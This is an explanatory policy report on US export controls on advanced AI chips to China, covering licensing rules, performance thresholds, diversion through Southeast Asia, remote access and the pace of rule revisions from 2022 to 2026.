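# US Export Controls on AI Chips: Infrequent Updates and Diversion Through Third Countries

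## How do US controls on AI chips work?

The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. Since October 2022, anyone who wants to ship such a chip there has needed a licence from the US government, and for most of that time officials have presumed they would refuse. The stated aim is to slow the modernisation of China's military, which could use the chips to train and run advanced AI models. Chinese companies have still obtained the computing power, often through firms in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere. Some critics blame rules that go too long without revision, while others blame decisions to loosen the rules or weak enforcement.

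The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The EAR apply to exports from the United States. They also apply after a chip's first sale, both to a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and to an "in-country transfer", where the chip stays in one foreign country but changes hands or use.

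A licence requirement means that the exporter must get permission before one of these movements takes place. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by Congress's audit office, officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State examine each application, and BIS has 90 days to decide or to refer the matter to the President. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees. Under the 2022 rule, applications for China start with a "presumption of denial", which means that the applicant has to produce enough evidence to change the reviewers' minds. A licence can also come with conditions. Under terms published in January 2026 for certain chip sales to China, the volume cannot exceed half of what the maker ships of the same product to US customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the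 United States (Federal Register, 2026).

Some sales that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead under a licence exception, a standing permission with its own terms. Under one exception, Notified Advanced Computing, a company planning to sell certain less sensitive chips to China notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days for an answer.

### Four kinds of control

Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on the product. The Commerce Control List gives each kind of sensitive item a number. Entry 3A090 covers chips above certain performance levels, and entry 4A090 covers the computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a server falls under 4A090 if it contains even one chip over the limit.

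The controls also depend on the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4 those that raise missile-technology concerns. The 2023 rule required a licence to send 3A090 and 4A090 items to a country in any of these groups, unless the country also belonged to one of two groups of closer partners. Reviewers were to presume approval for most of these destinations and denial for D:5 countries and Macau.

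Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were in none of the three groups. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licence requirement, would have covered them, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. A working licence requirement for chips going to those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil arrived only on 19 November 2026, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

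Other controls apply to specific companies. The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations whose activities the US government judges contrary to its security or foreign policy. A committee chaired by BIS decides which to list, and sellers then need a licence to supply them, even if they could supply an unlisted company in the same place without one. Newly registered companies can escape these controls because they are not yet on the list. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend each listing automatically to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. It then suspended the rule as part of tariff negotiations with China, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without publishing a rule, by sending it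 an "is informed" letter.

Finally, end-use controls depend on what the buyer plans to do with the items. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for items intended for a supercomputer or advanced chip production in China, even if the same items would not need one for another purpose. These controls generally apply only when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, about the intended use, so a seller who was convincingly deceived by the buyer may not have broken any rule.

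The four kinds of control overlap, and a sale has to comply with all of them. A server may not need a licence for its destination but still need one because of who is buying it.

### Chips from Taiwan and Chinese firms abroad

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the chips sold by the American company Nvidia. It makes them in Taiwan, and they can reach customers without entering the United States. The US has jurisdiction over these chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if its maker used certain US technology or software to produce it, or if the factory or a major component of it is a product of such technology. Nearly every factory that can make advanced AI chips uses American design software and machines, so the condition is easy to meet.

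BIS used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and in October 2022 it added versions for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers. The advanced computing version now applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller in Taipei therefore needs the same American licence to send a controlled chip to Shenzhen as a seller in California.

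The controls depend on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell these chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. Exporters were unsure whether this still held after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, into which the requirement had by then moved. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. Selling Nvidia's best chips to a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore required a licence, while selling them to a Malaysian-owned firm next door did not, at least until November 2026. Much of the diversion problem is the difficulty of distinguishing between two such firms.

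### How the rules measure a chip

Entry 3A090 relies mainly on two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. Manufacturers usually count it as two operations, so the advertised speed already includes the formula's factor of 2, and TPP is that speed times the bit length. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies by bit length, and the rule uses whichever precision gives the highest TPP. This stops a designer from making a chip seem slow by limiting its 16-bit speed while leaving it very fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

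Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the main data-centre version of the H100, but this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The export rule counts speed without sparsity, which is about 1,979 trillion, or half the advertised figure.

The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

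The applicable die area is roughly the area of the chip's logic circuits made with a modern manufacturing process. The controls include performance density because, if they limited only TPP, a designer could split one large chip into several small ones, each under the limit, and connect them in the server.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
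| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |

A data-centre chip falls into the stricter tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has less than half the TPP needed to reach it. The lower tier, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia presumably designed the H20 to stay just below this tier, since it misses the first threshold by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 of density.

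The H20 passed the formula's test, but in April 2025 BIS required a licence for it anyway. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS at first refused Nvidia's application, before President Trump overturned the decision. The formula also measures only arithmetic performance. It doesn't account for how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which the H20 does slightly faster than the H100.

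### From the designer to the data centre

In an ordinary sale that puts an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre, Nvidia first sends the design to TSMC, the foundry that makes the chip. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then mounts the chip with its memory and tests it. At this stage, foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer, or unless they can overcome the presumption in some other permitted way. This rule is aimed at unfamiliar designers who may be ordering on behalf of a Chinese company. When Nvidia places the order, there is no doubt about what the chip is.

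The finished chip goes to a server maker, which might be an American brand such as Dell or Supermicro, or a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. The server maker may sell directly to the data centre operator, but often it sells to a distributor, who sells to a reseller, who sells to the operator. Each seller is supposed to classify the goods, look up the destination, screen the buyer's name against the lists, find out who owns the buyer and ask what the servers are for.

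If the seller concludes that it needs a licence, it applies for one, and officials examine the deal. If it concludes that it does not, the deal normally goes ahead without advance review by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For a shipment leaving the United States, the exporter enters "NLR" ("no license required") on an electronic filing. BIS defines this entry as a certification by the exporter. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia requires no US export filing. Officials therefore normally review a sale in advance only if the parties have decided that they need a licence, so the review does not cover smugglers, who do not apply.

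Until November 2026, a sale from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned operator could go from factory to data centre without review by a US licensing officer. The new destination requirement adds an official check on shipments into Malaysia, unless the buyer falls under the exemption for US-headquartered companies. After delivery, compliance still depends largely on the people holding the servers. The EAR apply if the operator resells them, but the operator has to recognise this and ask for authorisation. US officials can make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be, but only after the sale.

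### What is unlawful, and when

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted. It is illegal when the actual user or destination needed a licence and nobody obtained one. A clear example is servers declared for a Malaysian company and then trucked to a port for shipment to China. Sending the same servers to a different Malaysian company with no Chinese parent might not have been a licensing offence before November 2026, although making a false statement on an export filing is itself an offence.

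Transshipment means sending goods to their destination through another country. It is a normal part of trade, and Singapore's economy in particular depends on it. It becomes unlawful only when it evades a licence requirement, so a large flow of chips through a port is little proof of evasion without evidence of where the chips went next.

Liability often depends on what a person knew. The EAR definition of knowledge, which NYU's compliance and enforcement site reproduces, covers both certainty about a circumstance and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. A distributor who deliberately avoids asking why a three-week-old company wants two thousand servers can therefore be legally treated as knowing the reason.

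This wording has been in the EAR since 1996, but BIS has only recently relied on all of it. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. The BIS part was based on what the company had reason to know. Not every penalty requires knowledge. A company that ships a listed product to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

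Remote access is the hardest of these ideas to fit into law about shipping goods. A Chinese company that rents computing power in a Malaysian data centre uses the chips over a network but never possesses them. Because the chips don't move, for years the rental did not in itself require a licence. But BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier could break the law by providing chips to a data centre if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the chips would be used to train AI models for a prohibited end use on behalf of a company headquartered in China.

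The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a licence if an exporter knows that the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each) to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later, but it exempts commercial recommender systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use American chips remotely ("super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI). The legality of rentals that began before the rule is less clear. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about it in the rule's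 text "significant but contestable".

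## Why would export controls weaken without regular revision?

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on companies that rent out computing power over the internet, a business its first chip rule had barely covered. It didn't issue a rule on those rentals until November 2026. Delays like this are the main reason to think export controls weaken if officials don't revise them regularly. The best-known people who warn of this argue that products, companies and trade routes change while the rules' text, lists and guidance stay the same.

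### The case for frequent updates

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (December 2024) that Chinese buyers react much faster than governments revise the controls. The United States and its allies had shown that they could update them about once a year, while Chinese buyers will make large and expensive bets at short notice. Once buyers find a gap, they have months to buy whatever it lets through. Allen therefore preferred quick, simple rules with frequent updates to an "exquisitely complex well-defined policy that comes too late".

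In a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, published in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Allen explained why revisions are slow. Several US departments have to agree on each one, and American companies lobby all of them. The US also has to persuade Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls on chipmaking equipment, because otherwise their companies could take over the sales that American companies lose. It takes about a year of talks to produce a document of more than 200 pages that everyone can accept.

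Members of Congress from both parties have made similar demands. In a 2023 statement, *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi*, Mike Gallagher, chairman of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for stronger rules that "clever PRC engineering, or creative K Street lawyering" could not undermine (K Street is where many Washington lobbyists have offices). Axios' *Lawmakers push for AI chip restrictions to counter China* (2025) reports that by January 2025 the committee's leaders wanted BIS to update the rules routinely, not just once a year. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, said the controls must remain "a moving target" (CNAS, 2023).

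The Biden administration accepted much of this reasoning. When it revised the rules in October 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that it planned to update them "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* (Henshall, 2023) reports only that annual updates were "likely". Neither version is a promise, and the plan could not bind the next administration. The next big package came out on 2 December 2024, about six weeks later than an annual schedule required.

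### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. That speed matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the H100's connections from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800. Both chips kept the AI arithmetic speed of the originals.

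BIS concluded that the redesigned chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in CSIS (2025)). Allen told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that the government had failed to anticipate how quickly Nvidia could develop the H800, which Chinese companies could buy in large numbers until October 2023 (Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025)). DeepSeek bought some and trained the model underlying its R1 system on about 2,000 H800s. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes R1's reasoning as close to that of OpenAI's o1.

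The 2023 revision dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance density. Officials credited the density limit with covering the A800 and H800, but dropping the connection test would have covered both chips by itself, since even the A800's total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 was over the existing limit.

Nvidia had to give up much more in its next chip for China, the H20, whose TPP is about 15% of the H100's. The revision thus made the best legal chip far worse at training, but it made less difference to inference, the running of a finished model, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, whom Allen's CSIS report cites, argued that the H20 was much worse value than the more advanced H200 for training but not for inference, and wanted the next update to ban it. The December 2024 package left it legal.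 Nvidia had at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s to China that year, for $12 billion.

The latest candidate is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card. In September 2026 China's industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). Orders reportedly reached 3 million cards in October (Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*). By November they had reportedly reached $70 billion, of which Nvidia could supply only about 1%, or about $700 million (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*). Buyers often order more than they need in a shortage, so the order totals probably overstate demand.

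| Chip | Rule in force | What kept it legal | What ended or limited sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | Connections slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s | October 2023 revision |
| H800 | October 2022 | Connections slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s | October 2023 revision |
| H20 | October 2023 | TPP cut to 2,368 | Licence requirement, April 2025 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Rules of September 2026 | Reported as compliant; a workstation card | Nvidia's limited supply |

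Not every chip in this table is a failure of the rules. One purpose of a threshold is to let companies sell what falls below it, and Raimondo said in 2023 that the administration did not want to be "more restrictive than necessary". A chip just under the threshold is evidence of atrophy only if it does what officials set the threshold to prevent. By BIS's own account, the A800 and H800 did so. The H20 is a harder case, because it was poor at training and good at inference. The RTX Pro 5500 may not belong in the sequence. Since 2023 the rules have been more lenient towards chips that are not designed for data centres, and the card may be legal for that reason.

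### Lists and definitions that fall behind

A list of companies is much easier to get around than a threshold, because it covers only the names on it, while a threshold also applies to chips that nobody has designed yet. In December 2022 the United States put YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker, on the Entity List with unusually broad restrictions. Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC's network could still get most American equipment through shell companies, of which its subsidiary XMC was arguably the most important. BIS did not list XMC until two years later. In the same period, TSMC made AI chips for shell companies acting for Huawei, which came to light only when a private research firm, TechInsights, took a product apart.

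More frequent updates would not have closed every such gap, because officials left some open on purpose. When BIS listed XMC, it gave the company a licence exception for a range of equipment. It left CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (ordinary computer memory), off the list, reportedly after objections from Japan. Many of Huawei's factories stayed off too, and one official said this was because the controls focused on advanced chip production. Patel raised a good objection to that judgement, telling Welch and Schneider that officials had misunderstood how factories work, since a company buys most of its equipment before it produces any chips.

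Some gaps came from uses that the rules did not cover. Companies trained AI on large quantities of weaker chips and used older lithography machines to make more advanced chips than regulators had expected (Domino Theory's *U.S. Tightens Restrictions on Semiconductors*). The 2022 and 2023 rules also left high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory built into an AI chip's package, largely unrestricted. Patel estimates that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Before the December 2024 rule, China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales, and much of that memory went into Huawei's AI chips.

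Remote access was different because BIS knew about it early, so a failure to foresee the problem cannot explain the three-year delay. Lawmakers were already complaining about cloud rentals before October 2023, when BIS asked cloud providers whether they could comply with further rules.

### Learning to comply on paper

Fixed rules also give buyers time to find ways around them. In 2022 the government restricted equipment for DRAM with features of 18 nanometres or less. According to Patel, CXMT relabelled its 17-nanometre process as 18.5 nanometres. The December 2024 rule replaced the label with physical measurements of the memory cells. Other buyers told suppliers they wanted equipment for ordinary 28-nanometre chips and then used it for 7-nanometre ones, according to Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. Much of the equipment works for both, so the suppliers could plausibly believe them.

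Patel sees the same learning in the sales figures. Equipment makers panicked when the October 2022 rule came out, then realised how much they could still sell. China's share of the major companies' sales rose from about 30% to the high 40s, peaking at 49% for some. Sales dipped again after the October 2023 revision but soon recovered.

This pattern fits the atrophy argument well, but Allen pointed out another explanation in the same conversation. Chinese factories were legally buying more equipment for older kinds of chips, and they were buying years ahead because they expected tighter rules. The figures also cover equipment, which can serve a permitted factory or a prohibited one. An H100 is controlled whoever buys it, so a misleading description of the buyer's plans doesn't by itself make it legal to ship to China.

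### Does a fixed threshold get weaker with age?

The atrophy argument is weakest for thresholds. The limit of 4,800 TPP dates from 2022, and since the 2023 revision dropped the connection test, the controls have automatically covered every data-centre chip that reaches it. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, exceeded the limit by only about 4%. The H100 has 3.3 times the limit, and Nvidia's published speeds for the B200, a later chip, imply a TPP of about 36,000, or 7.5 times the limit. Leaving the limit unchanged would therefore have made the controls stricter relative to the best American chips.

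A supporter of frequent revision can reply that the controls should be judged by what a Chinese company can do with the chips it is allowed to buy, not by how those chips compare with the ones American companies use. A company can do more with the same chips as developers find more efficient methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) emphasizes such gains, citing DeepSeek's work on memory management and synthetic data. A buyer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this requires more power and more connections between chips. I think the reply is partly right, but American developers also benefit from better algorithms and can apply them to much faster chips.

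The reply is more persuasive about features that TPP doesn't measure, such as the H20's fast memory. A threshold can therefore become outdated when a use that depends on such a feature becomes more important, but age alone doesn't make it outdated.

An old threshold can also become too strict. As ordinary products get faster, more of them exceed the limit, and companies have more reason to lobby for relief. If officials then raise the limit or approve sales above it, they weaken the controls deliberately. In 2026, the Commerce Department was tightening some controls and loosening others. It had prohibited Chinese buyers' subsidiaries from purchasing key components, but it had also authorised sales of more powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, according to a June policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD (2026)). The authorisation was deliberate,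 so a review would not have corrected it.

### Buying before the rules change

Regular revisions also give buyers a reason to stockpile, as Allen's own evidence shows. Huawei built up several years' supply of important American chips before restrictions tightened in 2020. In late July 2024, Reuters reported that the next rules would probably cover HBM, and by early August Chinese companies were buying it in huge quantities. The rule came out in December, and they had another month to buy before it took effect. Allen estimates that Chinese factories had meanwhile bought three to five years' worth of chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML reported that customers were struggling to install it as fast as it arrived.

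A fixed timetable would make stockpiling easier, since a buyer who expects new rules every October can order in the summer. Allen proposes acting faster and giving less warning. BIS can do this with an "is informed" letter, as it did for the H20 in April 2025, when Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge. Buyers had little time to stockpile, but Nvidia was left with chips designed for a market it could no longer freely supply. Patel defended the month's notice on HBM on similar grounds, because Nvidia had moved on to newer memory and Samsung could not easily sell its older stock elsewhere.

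Stockpiling before a new rule takes effect is only a limited objection to revising the controls, because without the rule buyers could have kept buying indefinitely. A stockpile delays the effect of a restriction, but with AI chips the delay helps buyers less each year as newer chips overtake the stockpiled ones. Stockpiled chipmaking equipment is a more serious problem because a factory can use it for many years and Chinese companies can study it to make their own.

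### The cost to companies and allies

The 2023 revision consisted of two main rules, of 295 and 141 pages. Every exporter of a possibly affected product has to work out what has changed, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules of 2022 to 2024, opens by complaining of a "continuous churn of updates". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank critical of the controls, also considers such changes unfair. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) argues that the government penalised Nvidia by changing the rules after the company had designed products to comply with them. A company that expects this may invest less in compliant products, and its customers may look for a supplier whose government is more predictable.

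A US-China Business Council survey gives some idea of the commercial pressure. Of the companies waiting for licences, 82% said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order (*America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, 2026). The companies have an interest in saying so, and they sell many things besides AI chips. They are also complaining about slow licensing, which would be a problem even if the rules never changed.

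Legal limits make it hard for allies to follow quick revisions. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, argued in testimony that allies need more legal authority and more staff to impose controls outside the existing international agreements, and need to believe that the controls serve their own security (Wolf). Chatham House adds that inconsistent American policy makes it hard for countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Its examples are mostly reversals, including President Trump's decision to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule and relax controls on the H200 while Congress pushed for tighter ones. Regular updates in a consistent direction might cause less trouble than reversals.

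Allen and the journalist Jordan Schneider blame complexity for much of the burden, and Schneider would rely more on the foreign direct product rule instead of negotiating for a year. But simple rules usually have to be broad, so they restrict more harmless trade, and forcing allies to comply could annoy them more than a 200-page compromise does. Broad rules also invite retaliation, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* points to China's licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals, which Western manufacturers need. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, thinks the chip controls have slowed China but still urges the government to calibrate any new ones carefully (Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025)).

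### Would China replace American chips anyway?

Some critics would reject the controls even if officials revised them perfectly. ITIF argues that cutting China off gives its companies a protected market and a strong reason to replace American suppliers. When restrictions stopped TSMC from making Huawei's Ascend 910 chip, Huawei moved production to mainland China and had an improved version by 2022. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* similarly argues that American limits on processors in the early 2000s encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Charles Wessner, also at CSIS, argues more mildly that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership (Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*).

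CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) found that the usefulness of export controls was "beginning to erode" and attributed this to the loss of the overwhelming technological lead that the United States once had. If this is correct, even monthly updates to the rules would not restore their effect.

The usual reply to the claim that export controls drive China's push for domestic chips is that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* makes this point, and ITIF's own figures support it. They include Chinese state investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. Beijing also reportedly told companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips in 2024, when the H20 was still legal. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the more recent American decision to sell H200s does not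 appear to have changed China's push for domestic chips. If so, it is harder to argue that withholding chips drives that push.

Production figures also support the case for the controls, at least for now. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that US production in 2026 would be equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, at least 43 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. Chinese AI scientists describe a shortage too. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said in January 2026 that the gap with the United States "might even be widening", as quoted in congressional testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD (2026)). Both testimonies come from supporters of controls, and a shortage today doesn't show who will be ahead in ten years. But the shortage makes it hard to believe that Chinese substitutes have already made the controls pointless.

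ITIF would keep strict controls on chipmaking equipment, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". But much of the evidence that slow revision fails, including the shell companies, the relabelled process and the years of advance purchases, comes from equipment, so these controls would need regular updates at least as much as the policy ITIF rejects.

### How to test the argument

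If controls weaken without regular revision, sales of a restricted type of product to China should fall after each revision and then recover as companies find new designs or routes. Patel's equipment figures roughly fit this pattern. Stockpiling could also produce it, so a test would need to compare products that buyers expected the government to restrict with similar products that they didn't. New chips should also cluster just below the current limit, each appearing within months of the rule. The H20, which is 32 TPP points below a limit, fits this prediction, but a few chips from one company are a small sample.

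If the argument is right, the share of suspicious purchases made by firms registered after the latest Entity List update should also grow as that update ages, then drop when BIS adds those firms to the list. If the share stays flat, the age of the list probably isn't the problem.

The most useful test would be to classify Chinese companies' computing power by its legal status when they obtained it. Some was legal because the rules had not caught up, as with the H800, and some because officials chose to permit it, as with the H200. The rest was illegal. If controls weaken for lack of revision, the first group should be large and grow between revisions. If most of the chips turn out to be H100s smuggled into China in breach of a 2022 rule, more frequent revision would have done little to stop them.

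## How often have the rules been revised since 2022?

Until January 2025, BIS tightened the chip controls about once a year. The next major rule tightening them came 22 months later. Officials were busy for much of that time, but a good deal of their work was approving sales they had previously blocked or postponing a rule they had already issued.

### The rules in order

The table below starts from the list of notices that the Congressional Research Service published on 2 December 2026. It adds the main decisions that BIS made by letter, guidance or announcement, which did not appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. An action counts as tightening if it made chips, or the means of making them, harder for Chinese companies to get. Several actions had more than one effect, and the label describes the main one.

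| Date | Federal Register | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Oct 2022 | 87 FR 62186 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tightening |
| Jan 2023 | 88 FR 2821 | Extension to Macau | Tightening |
| 25 Oct 2023 | 88 FR 73424, 73458 | New chip thresholds; licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tightening |
| Oct 2024 | 89 FR 80080 | Opening of a pre-approval programme to data centres worldwide | Loosening |
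| 5 Dec 2024 | 89 FR 96790, 96830 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 Entity List additions | Tightening |
| 15–16 Jan 2025 | 90 FR 4544, 5298 | AI Diffusion Rule; customer checks by chip factories and packagers | Tightening |
| Apr 2025 | None | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tightening |
| May 2025 | None | Promise to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosening |
| May 2025 | None | Guidance on Huawei's chips and on supplying data centres | Clarifying |
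| Jul–Aug 2025 | None | Approval of H20 sales | Loosening |
| Sept 2025 | 90 FR 42321 | End of pre-approval for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China | Tightening |
| 30 Sept 2025 | 90 FR 47201 | Affiliates Rule | Tightening |
| 12 Nov 2025 | 90 FR 50857 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Suspending |
| 15 Jan 2026 | 91 FR 1684 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales | Loosening |
| 31 May 2026 | None | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad | Clarifying |
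| 9 Nov 2026 | 91 FR 70789 | Longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule, to 10 Jan 2027 | Suspending |
| 19 Nov 2026 | 91 FR 74970 | Licences for five more countries and for remote access; repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Tightening |

Measured between publication dates, the October 2023 package came 377 days (about 12 months) after the first rule. The December 2024 package followed 407 days (13 months) later, and the January 2025 rules came 41 days after that. The November 2026 rule came 673 days (22 months) after the January 2025 rules.

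The 41-day interval is a poor guide to BIS's normal pace because the outgoing Biden administration published both sets of rules in its last seven weeks. They are probably best treated as a single burst of rulemaking.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but excluding it barely changes the long gap, because BIS published a separate rule on customer checks by chip factories and packagers the next day. That rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Excluding both January rules would lengthen the gap to 23 months.

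The Affiliates Rule matters much more to the count. It tightened controls broadly, though it was not specifically a chip rule, and including it splits the 22 months into gaps of 258 and 415 days. The longer gap is only eight days longer than the wait for the December 2024 package. So BIS was still issuing major restrictions at about its old pace in 2025, but the Affiliates Rule stayed in force for just six weeks.

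### Additions to the Entity List

Adding a company to the Entity List takes much less drafting than writing a new chip threshold, so the list better shows how closely officials were following the market. Additions before 2025 included 36 entities in China and Japan in December 2022, among them YMTC (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*). In October 2023, officials added 13 Chinese entities involved in designing advanced chips. In December 2024, they added 140 entities across China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

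The Trump administration kept up a fast pace at first, adding 143 entries between March and October 2025 by Miller & Chevalier's figures, but then stopped adding them.

| Date | Entries added | Under China |
|---|---|---|
| 16 Jan 2025 | 16 | 14 |
| Mar 2025 | 82 | At least 42 |
| Sept 2025 | 32 | 23 |
| 8 Oct 2025 | 29 | 19 |
| 23 Nov 2026 | 7 | 0 |

The Congressional Research Service reports in its text that no Chinese firms have been added to the Entity List since October 2025, but its appendix omits the October notice and includes seven additions from November 2026, some of which it ties to Alibaba. The notices resolve most of this inconsistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 19 entries under China, effective 8 October 2025. The seven November 2026 entries are all in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as Telecompaper's *US blacklists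 Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* confirms.

One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). If Apex counts as Chinese because of its owner, the pause in Chinese additions lasted 411 days. If only companies listed under China count, the pause had reached 420 days by 2 December 2026 and had not ended.

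Most of the other companies listed in November belong to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre business which BIS had long known about. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Entity List notice came 17 months after the inspection.

BIS could have acted sooner without proof of smuggling. It based the notice on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Officials may have held back to protect the criminal investigation, which the Justice Department had taken over, but the inspection had already alerted Megaspeed. Former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that BIS should have listed the company early and sent Nvidia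 a letter to halt its sales.

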